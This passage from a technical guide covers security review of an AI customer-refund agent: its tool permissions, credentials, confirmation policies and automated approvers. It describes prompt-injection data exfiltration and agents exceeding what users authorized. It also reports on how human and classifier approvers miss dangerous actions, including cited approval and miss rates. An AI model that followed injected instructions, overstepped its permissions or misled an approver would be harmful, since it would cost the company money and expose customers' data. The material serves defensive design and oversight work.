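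OpenAI mostly publishes principles instead. The *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, is the company's main form of transparency. It commits OpenAI to disclose more when system messages or local laws significantly change that behavior. UCSF, a university that uses OpenAI's products, tells its staff in *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* that the system instructions are not public because of concerns about security and misuse.

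Neumann and colleagues list several legitimate reasons for keeping prompts secret, including protecting proprietary methods and making it harder for users to get around safety rules. They also surveyed 109 users, who overwhelmingly wanted transparency about prompts. The survey is too small to settle what the public wants, and it didn't measure the downsides of disclosure.

Many prompts have already leaked, which weakens the security argument for keeping them secret. Patsakis and colleagues found that most vendors whose prompts contained any defense against injection relied only on telling the model to keep the prompt secret. Since their collection consists mainly of leaks, they warn against treating that instruction as an effective barrier. The instruction may sometimes work, because a collection of leaks cannot show how many prompts have stayed secret, but a company should still not approve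 an agent that becomes unsafe when someone reads its prompt.

Disclosing prompts to customers is a more limited option, and the US government has adopted a version of it. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told federal agencies that they may ask suppliers of language models for system-level prompts when they need more than the standard documentation. Agencies may also ask resellers what prompts and filters the resellers have added. The memo is about political neutrality rather than agent safety, but its approach would suit agents too, because a supplier can show a customer text that it would not want competitors to read.

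The company's own reviewers need the complete assembled text, even if outsiders receive only part of it. The refund company might tell the public when a refund is due and when a person makes the decision, but not which patterns make it suspect fraud. It can publish the $500 limit with little risk, because the payment system rejects larger refunds whether or not customers know the limit.

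## Tools and permission scopes

The company can publish its $500 limit because the payment system enforces it. A reviewer needs an inventory of the agent's tools and their credentials to check whether the agent's other actions have equally firm limits.

### The tool inventory

Each tool operation needs its own entry in the release evidence. An entry for "the payment system" would be too broad, because it could cover looking up a refund, issuing one or changing a payout account. OpenAI recommends recording every capability's owner, its expected effect and the deployments that may use it. Release reviewers also need to know the limits on each tool's inputs, its credential and permission scope, whether a repeated call duplicates the effect, and whether anyone can undo it.

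The inventory below assumes that the team made two fixes after the prompt review. Code now fills in the email address, and the refund tool holds any request above $100 until a team lead answers.

| Tool and owner | Effect | Input limits | Credential and scope | If repeated | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket`, support team | Returns the customer's message | The current ticket | Helpdesk token, `tickets.read` | No further effect | Nothing to undo |
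| `read_order`, shop team | Returns items, price and delivery address | Any order number | Shop token, `orders.read` and `orders.write` | No further effect | Nothing to undo, unless the data leaves the company |
| `get_tracking`, logistics team | Returns the carrier's status | Any tracking number | Carrier key, tracking only | No further effect | Nothing to undo |
| `issue_refund`, payments team | Sends money to the original payment method | Up to $500, held for approval above $100 | Payments token, `refunds.create` | Pays twice | Only if the customer sends the money back |
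| `send_email`, support team | Emails the customer | Address from the ticket, any text | Mail token, `mail.send` | Sends a second copy | No |

According to its entry, the `read_order` tool accepts any order number, although a ticket concerns one customer's orders. Its token also allows changes to orders, which the agent never makes. Perhaps someone reused a token from an older project.

The "if repeated" column matters because harnesses often retry a call that times out. If the payment went through and only the reply was lost, a retry sends the customer another $60. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The payments team could make refunds idempotent by requiring a key with each request and refusing any request whose key it has already processed. The key should be derived from the ticket number and the item. A random key would block the harness's retry, but if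 the model mistakenly requested the same refund again, the new request would have a new key and go through.

Model Context Protocol provides a machine-readable starting point for some of these fields. A server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or "open-world", meaning it deals with outside parties. By default, a client should assume that an unlabeled tool can write, destroy data, cause further effects when repeated and deal with outside parties. The tool's owner still has to confirm the labels, and none of them covers amounts or credentials.

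A language model can also draft entries. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), three people and a model labeled the same 120 tools using only their names, descriptions and input schemas. The model matched the human consensus on 95.8% of labels for main action but only 85.7% of labels for data sensitivity. The sample deliberately included ambiguous tools, so agreement might be higher on an ordinary inventory. But nobody ran the tools or read their code, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the descriptions are accurate. By contrast, the toolkit in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) scans a server's code for risky patterns, then runs the server in a sandbox and watches for capabilities such as file access, network requests and command execution.

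### The arithmetic of permission

A permission here means one action on one resource with particular arguments, such as a $60 refund on a given order. The agent can complete an action only if a tool exposes it, the credential allows it and the target system permits it. The actions that meet all three conditions are the agent's effective permissions.

```
effective permission = what the tools expose
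                       ∩ what the credential allows
                       ∩ what the target system permits

excess permission    = what is granted − what the task needs
```

For the refund agent, the sets look like this.

| Action | Tools expose | Credential allows | Target system permits | Effective permission | Task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Any order | Any order | Any order | Any order | Orders of the customer who wrote the ticket |
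| Change orders | Nothing | Any order | Orders not yet shipped | Nothing | Nothing |
| Issue refunds | Up to $500, with approval above $100 | Any amount | Up to $500 | Up to $500, with approval above $100 | The same |
| Send email | The address on the ticket | Any address | Any address | The address on the ticket | The same |
| Change payout accounts | Nothing | Nothing | Any account | Nothing | Nothing |

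The agent's excess effective permission is access to every other customer's orders. Its credential also includes the right to change orders, which no tool can currently use. That right does no harm until someone adds an order-editing tool, so a reviewer should subtract the task's needs from the credential as well as from the intersection. Unused rights tend to accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes for new features but keep all their old scopes when features are removed.

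The table also shows how firm each limit is. Two systems stop a $700 refund, but only the email tool's code restricts messages to the address on the ticket, so one bug there would let messages go to any address.

A list of OAuth scopes fills in only the credential column. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that the list does not define what the user may do. The reviewer therefore has to get the user's permissions from the target system.

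When several tools lead to the same data, the intersection applies to each tool separately, and the agent gets the union of the results. *MCP-38* makes this point about attackers, who gain the combined capabilities of every tool once they manipulate the agent. Narrowing `read_order` achieves very little if the company leaves in place a reporting tool that can also return orders.

### Shells and general web requests

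Suppose an engineer gives the agent a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes, to unpack attachments. The tools now expose almost anything a program on that machine can do. If the shell can reach the mail token, the model can write a short script that emails anyone, despite the fixed address in `send_email`. The agent can also use its right to change orders, even though no one has edited a scope. In the formula, the first set is now so large that only the credential and the target system still limit the agent.

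A shell can also give an agent more credentials, because it can read keys that other programs have left on the machine. One platform that IBM's penetration testers attacked had certificates in the environment where users' code ran.

A tool that can request any web address causes a similar problem, even if it looks read-only. The model can put private data in the address, which sends that data to whoever runs the site. The Frontier Model Forum describes this attack and one defense, which is to stop agents from automatically fetching addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

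An inventory entry for a shell therefore has to list the files, credentials and network destinations that a command could reach. A shell in an empty container with no outbound connections is a modest risk. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the service credentials so that the agent never has them. For the refund agent, it is easier to replace the shell with a tool that only unpacks attachments.

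Excess permission matters partly because models don't reliably choose the weakest tool that does the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes picked a more powerful tool than they needed. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time, and newer models may do better. Tool failures made the problem substantially worse, so if an agent tries the shell, the likeliest reason is that its refund tool keeps timing out. Labelling tools by privilege might steer models toward weaker ones, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use hints like MCP's.

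### Dangerous combinations

A reviewer who checks the tool inventory one row at a time will not notice that a stranger could ask the agent to email them another customer's delivery address. This attack requires both `read_order` and `send_email`, and each tool's entry looks reasonable on its own.

The "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outward communication can let an attacker steal data through an agent. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and the agent follows them by collecting private data and sending it out. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent collects sensitive messages and forwards them. Narrowing any one of the three parts can prevent the attack. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, see less of the inbox, or write only to approved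 recipients.

The refund agent has to accept tickets from strangers, since any customer may open one. Restricting email to the address on the ticket doesn't stop a stranger from receiving another customer's details, because the stranger's own address is on the ticket. The remaining option is to limit `read_order` to the ticket opener's own orders, so that an injected instruction can at worst send customers their own details. The check that an order belongs to the ticket opener has to rely on something a stranger can't simply type, such as a signed-in account. Customers who bought as guests would then have to wait for staff, which is the kind of lost usability the Forum tells deployers to weigh.

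This fix does not prevent refund losses, because a persuasive ticket and a refund tool can cause one without any private data. A reviewer who checks only for the trifecta would therefore miss the refund agent's most obvious risk. OpenAI adds a shell with unrestricted outbound connections to the list of bad pairs, because the combination can bypass higher-level controls. The refund agent's five tools make only ten pairs, so a reviewer can check them all by hand.

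### How much damage the agent could do

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems the agent can access, what it can do with them and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

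Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 tickets a day and can make one refund per ticket, and staff check the refund total each morning. Suppose also that the team is considering whether to restrict `read_order` to the customer's own orders, and whether to have the payment system stop the agent's unapproved refunds once they total $10,000 in a day, until a manager releases more.

| Measure | Before the changes | After the changes |
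|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Every order, refunds up to $500, email to the ticket's address | The same, but only the customer's own orders |
| Effective blast radius | $200,000 a day in wrong refunds, wrong refunds that a team lead approves, and any customer's address | $10,000 a day, plus wrong refunds that a team lead approves |
| Maximum completed effect | $200,000 in refunds and up to 2,000 disclosed orders | $10,000 in refunds |

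The agent can refund up to $100 without asking, then go on to the next ticket. Before the changes, nothing interrupted it until the morning check, by which time it could have paid 2,000 refunds of $100 each. The maximum completed effect was therefore $200,000. A limit on each action does not limit the total unless the number of actions is also limited.

Approval reduces these figures only for the routes it covers. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls what that route sends, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and approval does not close other routes by which the data could leave. The figures also hold only if the controls work. If the daily cap were enforced in the harness and a second interface to the payment system bypassed it, the true blast radius would still be $200,000.

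### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent's permissions depend on whose credential it uses. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the security chief of the data company Immuta, says the first thing he wants to know about an agent is whether it has its own identity or works from a user's permissions. Scott argues that agents deserve less trust than the people they work for, because they finish tasks in ways that nobody foresaw when granting access.

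If the refund agent ran under a team lead's account, it would inherit the team lead's right to approve refunds and could approve its own $300 requests. The logs would show the team lead's name for everything it did. Its permissions would also change without a release whenever the team lead's job changed. OpenAI recommends a separate identity for the agent, which lets the company limit, trace and revoke its access without affecting anyone else's.

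An agent that has its own identity and serves everyone needs access to everyone's data, and can then give one person's data to another. For example, it could show a customer someone else's order, which the customer has no right to see. An on-behalf-of token can solve this by naming both the user and the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how an authorization server issues such a token with the two in separate fields, so that the receiving system can check both. The order system could then return only what that customer may see. But customers have no right to issue refunds, so the agent needs its own permission to do that.

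The arrangement gets harder when one agent passes work to another. Scott's rule is that the second agent should get only what its part of the work requires. According to *Overlaying Governance*, OAuth's designers did not plan for such chains, which can require several nested tokens. *AI Identity* reports that a NIST project and industry guidance both describe the lack of a standard format for these chains as a barrier to adoption. Until a standard exists, a reviewer can pick a few log entries and check whether they trace back to the original request. A log that shows only a service account reading sensitive data would fail that check.

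### Standing scopes and scopes for one task

A standing scope is available whether or not the current task needs it. The alternative is to issue a narrow credential when a task starts and let it expire when the task ends. For example, when a customer's ticket arrives, the authorization server could issue a one-hour token that covers that customer's orders and refunds of up to $100 on them.

An agent needs a credential in order to request one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) solves this circular problem by separating identity from authority. The agent starts with a credential that proves which program it is but gives it no right to act. It receives that right only after a check of the user, the policy and the requested call. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in granting permissions this way but notes that it reduces usability, especially for recurring tasks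 such as updating a calendar every day.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested whether narrow credentials block harmful actions that a model has already chosen. A model read content containing a malicious instruction and chose its next action. The test system then submitted the same request under a broad credential and under three kinds of task-scoped credential, so that randomness in the model could not affect the comparison. Across 128 scenarios and five small open models, the broad credential let harmful actions through in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. The scoped credentials let no harmful actions through and blocked no permitted requests.

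The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the scope the researcher had written. Any correctly built check would have stopped every such action. In a small extension using tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with its own scoring, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad credential and in none of 24 with the scoped one, although the agent completed few of the tasks in either case. In the main experiment, the models followed the malicious instructions equally often regardless of the credential, because scoping takes effect only after a model tries to act.

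Hagverdiyev wrote each scope by hand. A company whose agents handle many kinds of task would need software to choose the scopes, and Noyan (2026) tested whether it can in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The September experiment used 600 task descriptions that a language model wrote for the six departments of an invented company. Each description had a label listing which of 15 permissions the task needed, and an expert's independent labels matched these almost perfectly. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, to predict the permissions from 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100. Noyan also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same task with six examples, and used a simple word-frequency method as a baseline.

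| Method | Tasks given a permission they didn't need | Tasks denied a permission they needed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |

Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged over the 15. Granting an unneeded permission gives an attacker something to use, while omitting a needed one stops the work or sends it to a person.

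For the main result, Noyan weights each permission by its risk and compares each setup with an agent that holds all 15 permissions all the time. Limits by department removed 27.9% of that weighted total, and adding the trained model raised the reduction to 84.4%. Few careful companies would start by granting all 15, but the model also removed 78.3% of what remained after the department limits, which is still a large reduction.

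However, the score also rises when a system removes permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined system left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep that figure below 10% with a precision of at least 0.90, and no setting met both conditions.

The architecture also had rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. These rules made no measurable difference while the trained model was working. Without the model, they cut the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks would not have used both permissions, but the rules applied because the department held both. Noyan concludes that such rules should act when the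 agent tries to use the second permission, which the experiment did not test.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't measure how the system performs under attack. An attacker who can influence the task description can obtain extra permissions, and the refund agent's task description would be the ticket, which a stranger writes. The agent's tasks are so alike that ordinary code can set its scope from the customer's account, without a model reading the ticket.

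One of Noyan's findings is useful even to companies that never build such a system. A single permission, `database_read`, accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted risk because the same label covers both harmless and sensitive data, a problem that a better model could not have fixed. Noyan also estimated that using a fixed list of approved cases to decide when an agent may send external email would raise precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and reduce the share of tasks denied something they needed from 21% to 18%. Splitting a broad permission into narrower ones may therefore achieve more than improving the way it is granted.

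### How well static rules find excess permission

Checking an agent's configuration with a scanner takes fewer resources. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,187 configurations from six sources. About 43% of the declared capabilities went beyond what the task needed. The scanner combines five rules that compare words in the task with words in the capabilities. For example, one rule looks for permissions stronger than the task's verbs suggest.

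The usual score for such a scanner is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of excess capabilities that the scanner flags). Flagging every capability gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.43, for an F1 of 0.601. The five rules together reach an F1 of 0.654, with a precision of 0.511 and a recall of 0.910. A language model that was not used to make the labels scored 0.695.

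This means that if 43 of 100 capabilities were in excess, the rules would flag about 77 capabilities, about 38 of them wrongly. A reviewer who read only the flagged capabilities would skip the other 23, including about four that the agent should not have.

The overall score also hides large differences between the sources.

| Source | Flag everything | Five rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
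| CrewAI agents in public code | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n workflow templates | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| Public MCP servers | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| SWE-agent coding runs | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| InjecAgent attack tests | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| Synthetic configurations | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

The highest scores, on the InjecAgent data and the synthetic configurations, are the least informative. In the InjecAgent data, the tool that the task needs always comes first, so a rule that flags everything after the first item gets a perfect score without using any of the text. In the synthetic configurations, the researchers added the excess themselves. On the MCP servers and the coding runs, the five rules did no better than flagging everything.

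The gains on CrewAI and n8n look more genuine, but the labels there are less certain. Two language models made them, and a capability counted as excess only if both models judged that the task didn't need it. The models agreed moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The labels for the coding runs have a different flaw, since they treat a capability as unnecessary if it went unused in a single run.

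A buyer told that a scanner "detects over-privilege" should therefore ask how it compares with flagging everything, on configurations like the buyer's own. Zhao likewise asks for a trivial baseline on each data source before accepting such a claim. Narrow rules can still be worth running. For the privilege escalation rule, 81% of flags were correct, so they are worth checking promptly, but the rule found only 1% of the excess privilege, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that an agent's permissions are appropriate.

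Scanners are most useful for long lists, such as the 622 capabilities declared by one MCP server in the collection. A person can read the refund agent's five entries in a few minutes. This manual review is necessary because the configurations in CatchBench have no fields for approval steps or for limits on what a tool may access. The scanner assesses each capability as a whole. A correct scanner would leave `read_order` unflagged because a refund agent needs it, even though the tool can return every other customer's orders.

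## Confirmation policies

The agent's permissions determine which refunds it can make, and a confirmation policy determines which of those need a person's approval. The refund tool already holds any request above $100 until a team lead answers. This rule doesn't specify, among other things, what the team lead reads before answering or what happens to the ticket if they have gone home.

### The policy for the refund agent

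A usable policy has an entry for every class of action, including those that need no approval. The time limits below are examples, and the $10,000 daily cap is the one the team was already considering.

| Action | Condition | Approver | What the approver sees | How long the approval lasts | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket, order or tracking status | The order belongs to the person who opened the ticket | None needed | – | – | – |
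| Email the customer | Code fills in the address from the ticket | None needed | – | – | – |
| Refund | Up to $100, while the day's unapproved refunds total less than $10,000 | None needed | – | – | – |
| Refund | More than $100, up to $500 | Team lead on shift | Item, price, amount, carrier's status, customer's message and past refunds, and the rule that requires approval | 30 minutes, for one payment | A second team lead gets the request after two hours. After one working day it lapses unpaid and staff take the ticket |
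| Further unapproved refunds | The day's total has reached $10,000 | Manager responsible for the refund budget | Number of refunds, the reasons for them and a normal day's total | Until midnight, up to a stated amount | The agent makes no more unapproved refunds that day |
| Refund above $500, change to a payout account, email to any other address | Always | Nobody can approve it | – | – | The request fails immediately |

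The bottom row is there so that nobody mistakes a prohibited action for one that needs a more senior approver.

The information shown to the approver deserves the most care. A request that reads "Parcel lost, refund recommended" gives the team lead only the model's opinion, which an injected instruction in the ticket may have shaped and which could persuade the team lead to approve a bad refund. The facts should come directly from the order system and the carrier. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the automated approver in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the approver never receives the agent's own messages, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

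*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) is a design for a checkpoint between agents and their tools. When a rule stops a call, the checkpoint shows the approver the rule next to the call. The design marks each permission as automatic, needing confirmation or forbidden, and an agent that delegates work can't downgrade "needs confirmation" to "automatic" for the next agent. The system is still under construction and has no results yet.

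If nobody answers a confirmation request, the refund agent should not pay. A policy that paid after a timeout would approve refunds whenever reviewers were too busy to respond. A timeout isn't a refusal either, and OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to the automated approver in Codex, distinguishes the two by telling the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. While it waits, the refund agent could move on to the next ticket. Tenten describes similar behavior in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which, when running in Codex, can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, but waits for an answer on consequential choices.

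### A click compared with a grant

Suppose the harness asks for approval in its own chat window. When the team lead clicks "Approve", the harness logs the click and calls the refund tool with the credential it uses for every refund. Nothing in the request shows whether anyone clicked, so the payment system would still issue the refund if a bug made the harness skip the question.

With a grant, the harness asks the authorization server for permission to make one particular refund. The server contacts the team lead through its own channel, perhaps an authenticator app on their phone. Once the lead approves, the server records the decision and issues a token stating what was approved. The payment system checks the refund against that token before paying.

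*AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), a September 2026 draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), accepts only a grant from the authorization server as authorization. In the passage Zhao quotes, confirmations in the agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and each one must be tied to such a grant. AIMS replaced a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which the group had adopted. In the June version of that earlier draft, Kasselman (2026) says that the agent should turn a local click into a request to the server, which makes the final decision. Both texts are drafts and create no legal duty, but the rule is sensible for payments.

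If a stored approval omits the amount, a refund that nobody approved can go through. For example, a customer's order contains a $180 jacket and $300 boots, and the customer reports that the jacket never arrived. The agent requests a $180 refund, the team lead approves it, and the harness stores "refund approved" on the ticket. Before the payment goes out, the customer adds that the boots were missing too, and the agent now requests $480. The harness finds an approval on the ticket and lets the call through, and the payment system pays because the amount is below $500. Nobody approved $480, but every check passed and the log correctly records that a team lead approved a refund on this ticket.

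A grant for the jacket would contain something like this:

```
approved by    team lead, signed in with a passkey
order          20418
pay to         original card for that order
amount         $180.00
valid until    14:30 today
uses           1
```

The payment system would compare $480 with $180 and reject the payment, and the harness would have to request approval again. The expiry matters because the facts can change. If the carrier finds the jacket the next morning, the previous day's approval should no longer authorize the payment.

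A single-use grant also has to allow an identical retry after a lost reply, which is safe if the refund tool is idempotent. Product manager Vivek Vuppala writes in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that any changed detail should need a fresh confirmation. He also points out that a confirmation is meaningless if the agent can click its own approve button, as agents that operate a computer's screen might. For higher-risk requests, he wants proof that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap. In Codex, a person who overrules the automated approver similarly authorizes only one retry of the exact action it denied, and the approver may still refuse.

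The standards don't yet cover all of this. Kasselman notes that the existing protocol for approval by phone works poorly when the need for confirmation arises mid-task. Zhao found that the minimum audit fields in AIMS include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a company that logged only the minimum might be unable to show which payment someone had approved. A small company could get much of the same protection by having its payment system hold refunds above $100 until a team lead approves them there. Either way, the record shows what the team lead approved but not whether they understood it.

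### What 60 requests a day do to attention

If 400 tickets a day lead to a refund request and 15% of the requests are for more than $100, the team lead has 60 requests a day to decide. If one in 500 of these is wrong, the lead sees a bad one about every eight days.

A team lead who approved everything unread would be right 99.8% of the time. They would seldom hear about the exceptions, because customers have little reason to complain about receiving money they weren't owed. Reading each request properly, at two minutes apiece, would take two hours a day. The tendency to trust the machine is called automation bias, and under the EU AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems should stay aware of it.

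The best published data on how users respond to confirmation prompts comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They seem to consider substantive decisions but approve routine commands without much thought.

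Anthropic also tested this directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The refund team lead would reach 50 requests before the end of every working day.

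The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. A team lead responsible for protecting the refund budget would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because it compares testers working under the same conditions.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was above 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. By mid-2026, though, a quarter of interactive sessions started with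 permission checks switched off, which looks more like giving up on the prompts.

As models improve, approvers have even less reason to expect a problem in the request in front of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to carry out unauthorized transactions and drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of internal coding tasks. If a new model halved the refund agent's errors, the company would lose less money overall, but the team lead would see a bad request only about every 17 days.

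### Automated approvers

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer the option to have a second model approve an agent's actions. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. In OpenAI's version, Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often this way than in manual mode.

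Published error rates vary greatly with the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the outside stress test of auto mode that produced the highest published rate for an automated approver.

| Approver | Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 1,053 dangerous commands | 86% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 11% | – |
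| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 128 ambiguous requests, outside test | 81% | – |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped | 9.7% | – |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
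| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |

The 81% and the 11% probably differ so much because the outside test used requests where it was unclear what the user had allowed. Many risky changes in that test also never reached the classifier, since auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a check. Anthropic found a related weakness in the 52 real cases, where the classifier usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. OpenAI's 0.7% covers only the most serious kinds of injection. It rises to 9.8% when deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to need blocking.

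Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Claude Code's approver reads the user's messages to find out what the user authorized, which makes sense when the user owns the code. This wouldn't work for refunds, because the refund agent's user is the customer, who wants the money and has no authority to approve it. An automated refund approver would have to use the company's policy to determine what is permitted, and compare the claim with the order and tracking records. The tests in these sources don't report error rates for that task, so the company would need to measure its own.

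If the coding figures did carry over, the approver would be most useful for sorting requests. If one request in 500, a little over eight days' worth, were bad, an approver that missed 17% of bad requests and blocked 0.4% of good ones would flag about three, and nearly a third of its flags would be correct. The team lead could review those three carefully. At that rate, a bad refund would get past the automated approver about every seven weeks.

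Having a person skim the requests that an automated approver allows might add little. In Anthropic's experiment, the approver allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had stopped only six of those.

Neither company presents its approver as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The payment system's $500 limit therefore has to stay, whether a person or an automated system approves the refunds below it.

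### Whether a person should approve every action

At a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, US officials disagreed about how involved people must be in AI agents' work (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. Rojas would let the tools do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring.

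The two positions may differ less than they seem to. Phogat didn't say that a person must approve each action, and someone who sets the limits, watches the totals and can stop the agent is arguably in the loop. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that prompts users passively click through may create only the illusion of oversight.

The strongest reason to have a person approve each large refund is that they can notice something no rule anticipated, such as five customers telling the same story in the same words, but only if they read the requests. Evidence from coding agents suggests that people are less likely to read requests when they are asked to approve more of them. The case for requiring approval of every action is therefore weakest for agents that make many small, similar requests, and much stronger for an agent that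 proposes two contracts a week.

The company has several ways to reduce the 60 requests.

**Thresholds.** Suppose 40 of the requests are for $200 or less. Raising the approval threshold to $200 would leave 20 a day to review and save 80 minutes of reading. At the same error rate, one bad refund of at most $200 would go out unreviewed every 12 or 13 days, an average loss of no more than $16 a day. The error rate could rise, however, because people who learn the threshold can keep their claims below it. A cap on the daily total limits that loss, but the company has to base it on real volumes. If the 340 smaller refunds in the original example averaged $60, they would total $20,400 a day. The $10,000 cap would then stop the agent halfway through every day, and the manager would get used to clicking to release more money.

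Batch approval suits claims that share a fact. When a carrier confirms that it lost a van carrying 25 parcels, the team lead can check the notice once and approve a single grant that lists the 25 orders and amounts. Zhao defends this kind of approval, arguing that someone can still check each action against the grant. Batching 25 unrelated claims would save clicks but make a bad claim easier to miss.

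**Reversible actions.** Experienced Claude Code users can rely on watching and interrupting partly because version control lets them restore a file. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from customers' agents were irreversible, giving an email to a customer as an example. The refund agent sends such emails all day, and its payments are nearly as hard to undo. The payment system could hold each refund for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it, but this would slow the service. A person or an automated check would still have to examine the queue during that time.

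For this agent, a sensible first version would combine batch approval for confirmed carrier losses with an automated check that puts doubtful requests at the top of the team lead's list. The team lead would keep deciding every refund above $100 until the company had measured its own error rates, and could then consider a higher threshold.

The company can't measure those rates quickly from ordinary operation, because three months would bring only about 11 bad requests and it might never identify some of them. It could use the method of Anthropic's experiment and slip three invented bad requests a week into the queue, set up so that approving one never pays anybody. That would add 39 cases in three months and would also raise the frequency of bad requests from one in 500 to about one in 110. If the team lead caught only one in seven, as the testers did, a security reviewer should treat refunds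 of up to $500 as effectively unapproved when estimating how much the agent could lose.

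## Prohibited actions and how they are enforced

Nobody can approve a refund above $500, a change to a payout account or an email to an address that isn't on the ticket. A reviewer wants evidence that the agent cannot complete these actions. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, recommends in its *General controls* that organizations document prohibited autonomous actions in their governance and reflect them in technical policy.

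### From a vague ban to a checkable rule

A testable rule names the actor, the action, the object and the condition that makes the action forbidden. A policy line such as "The agent must never harm customers" is not testable, because two reviewers could disagree about whether refusing a refund counts as harm. The team can write testable rules by asking what damage the agent could do with each of its tools.

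| Vague ban | Actor | Action | Object | Forbidden when | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
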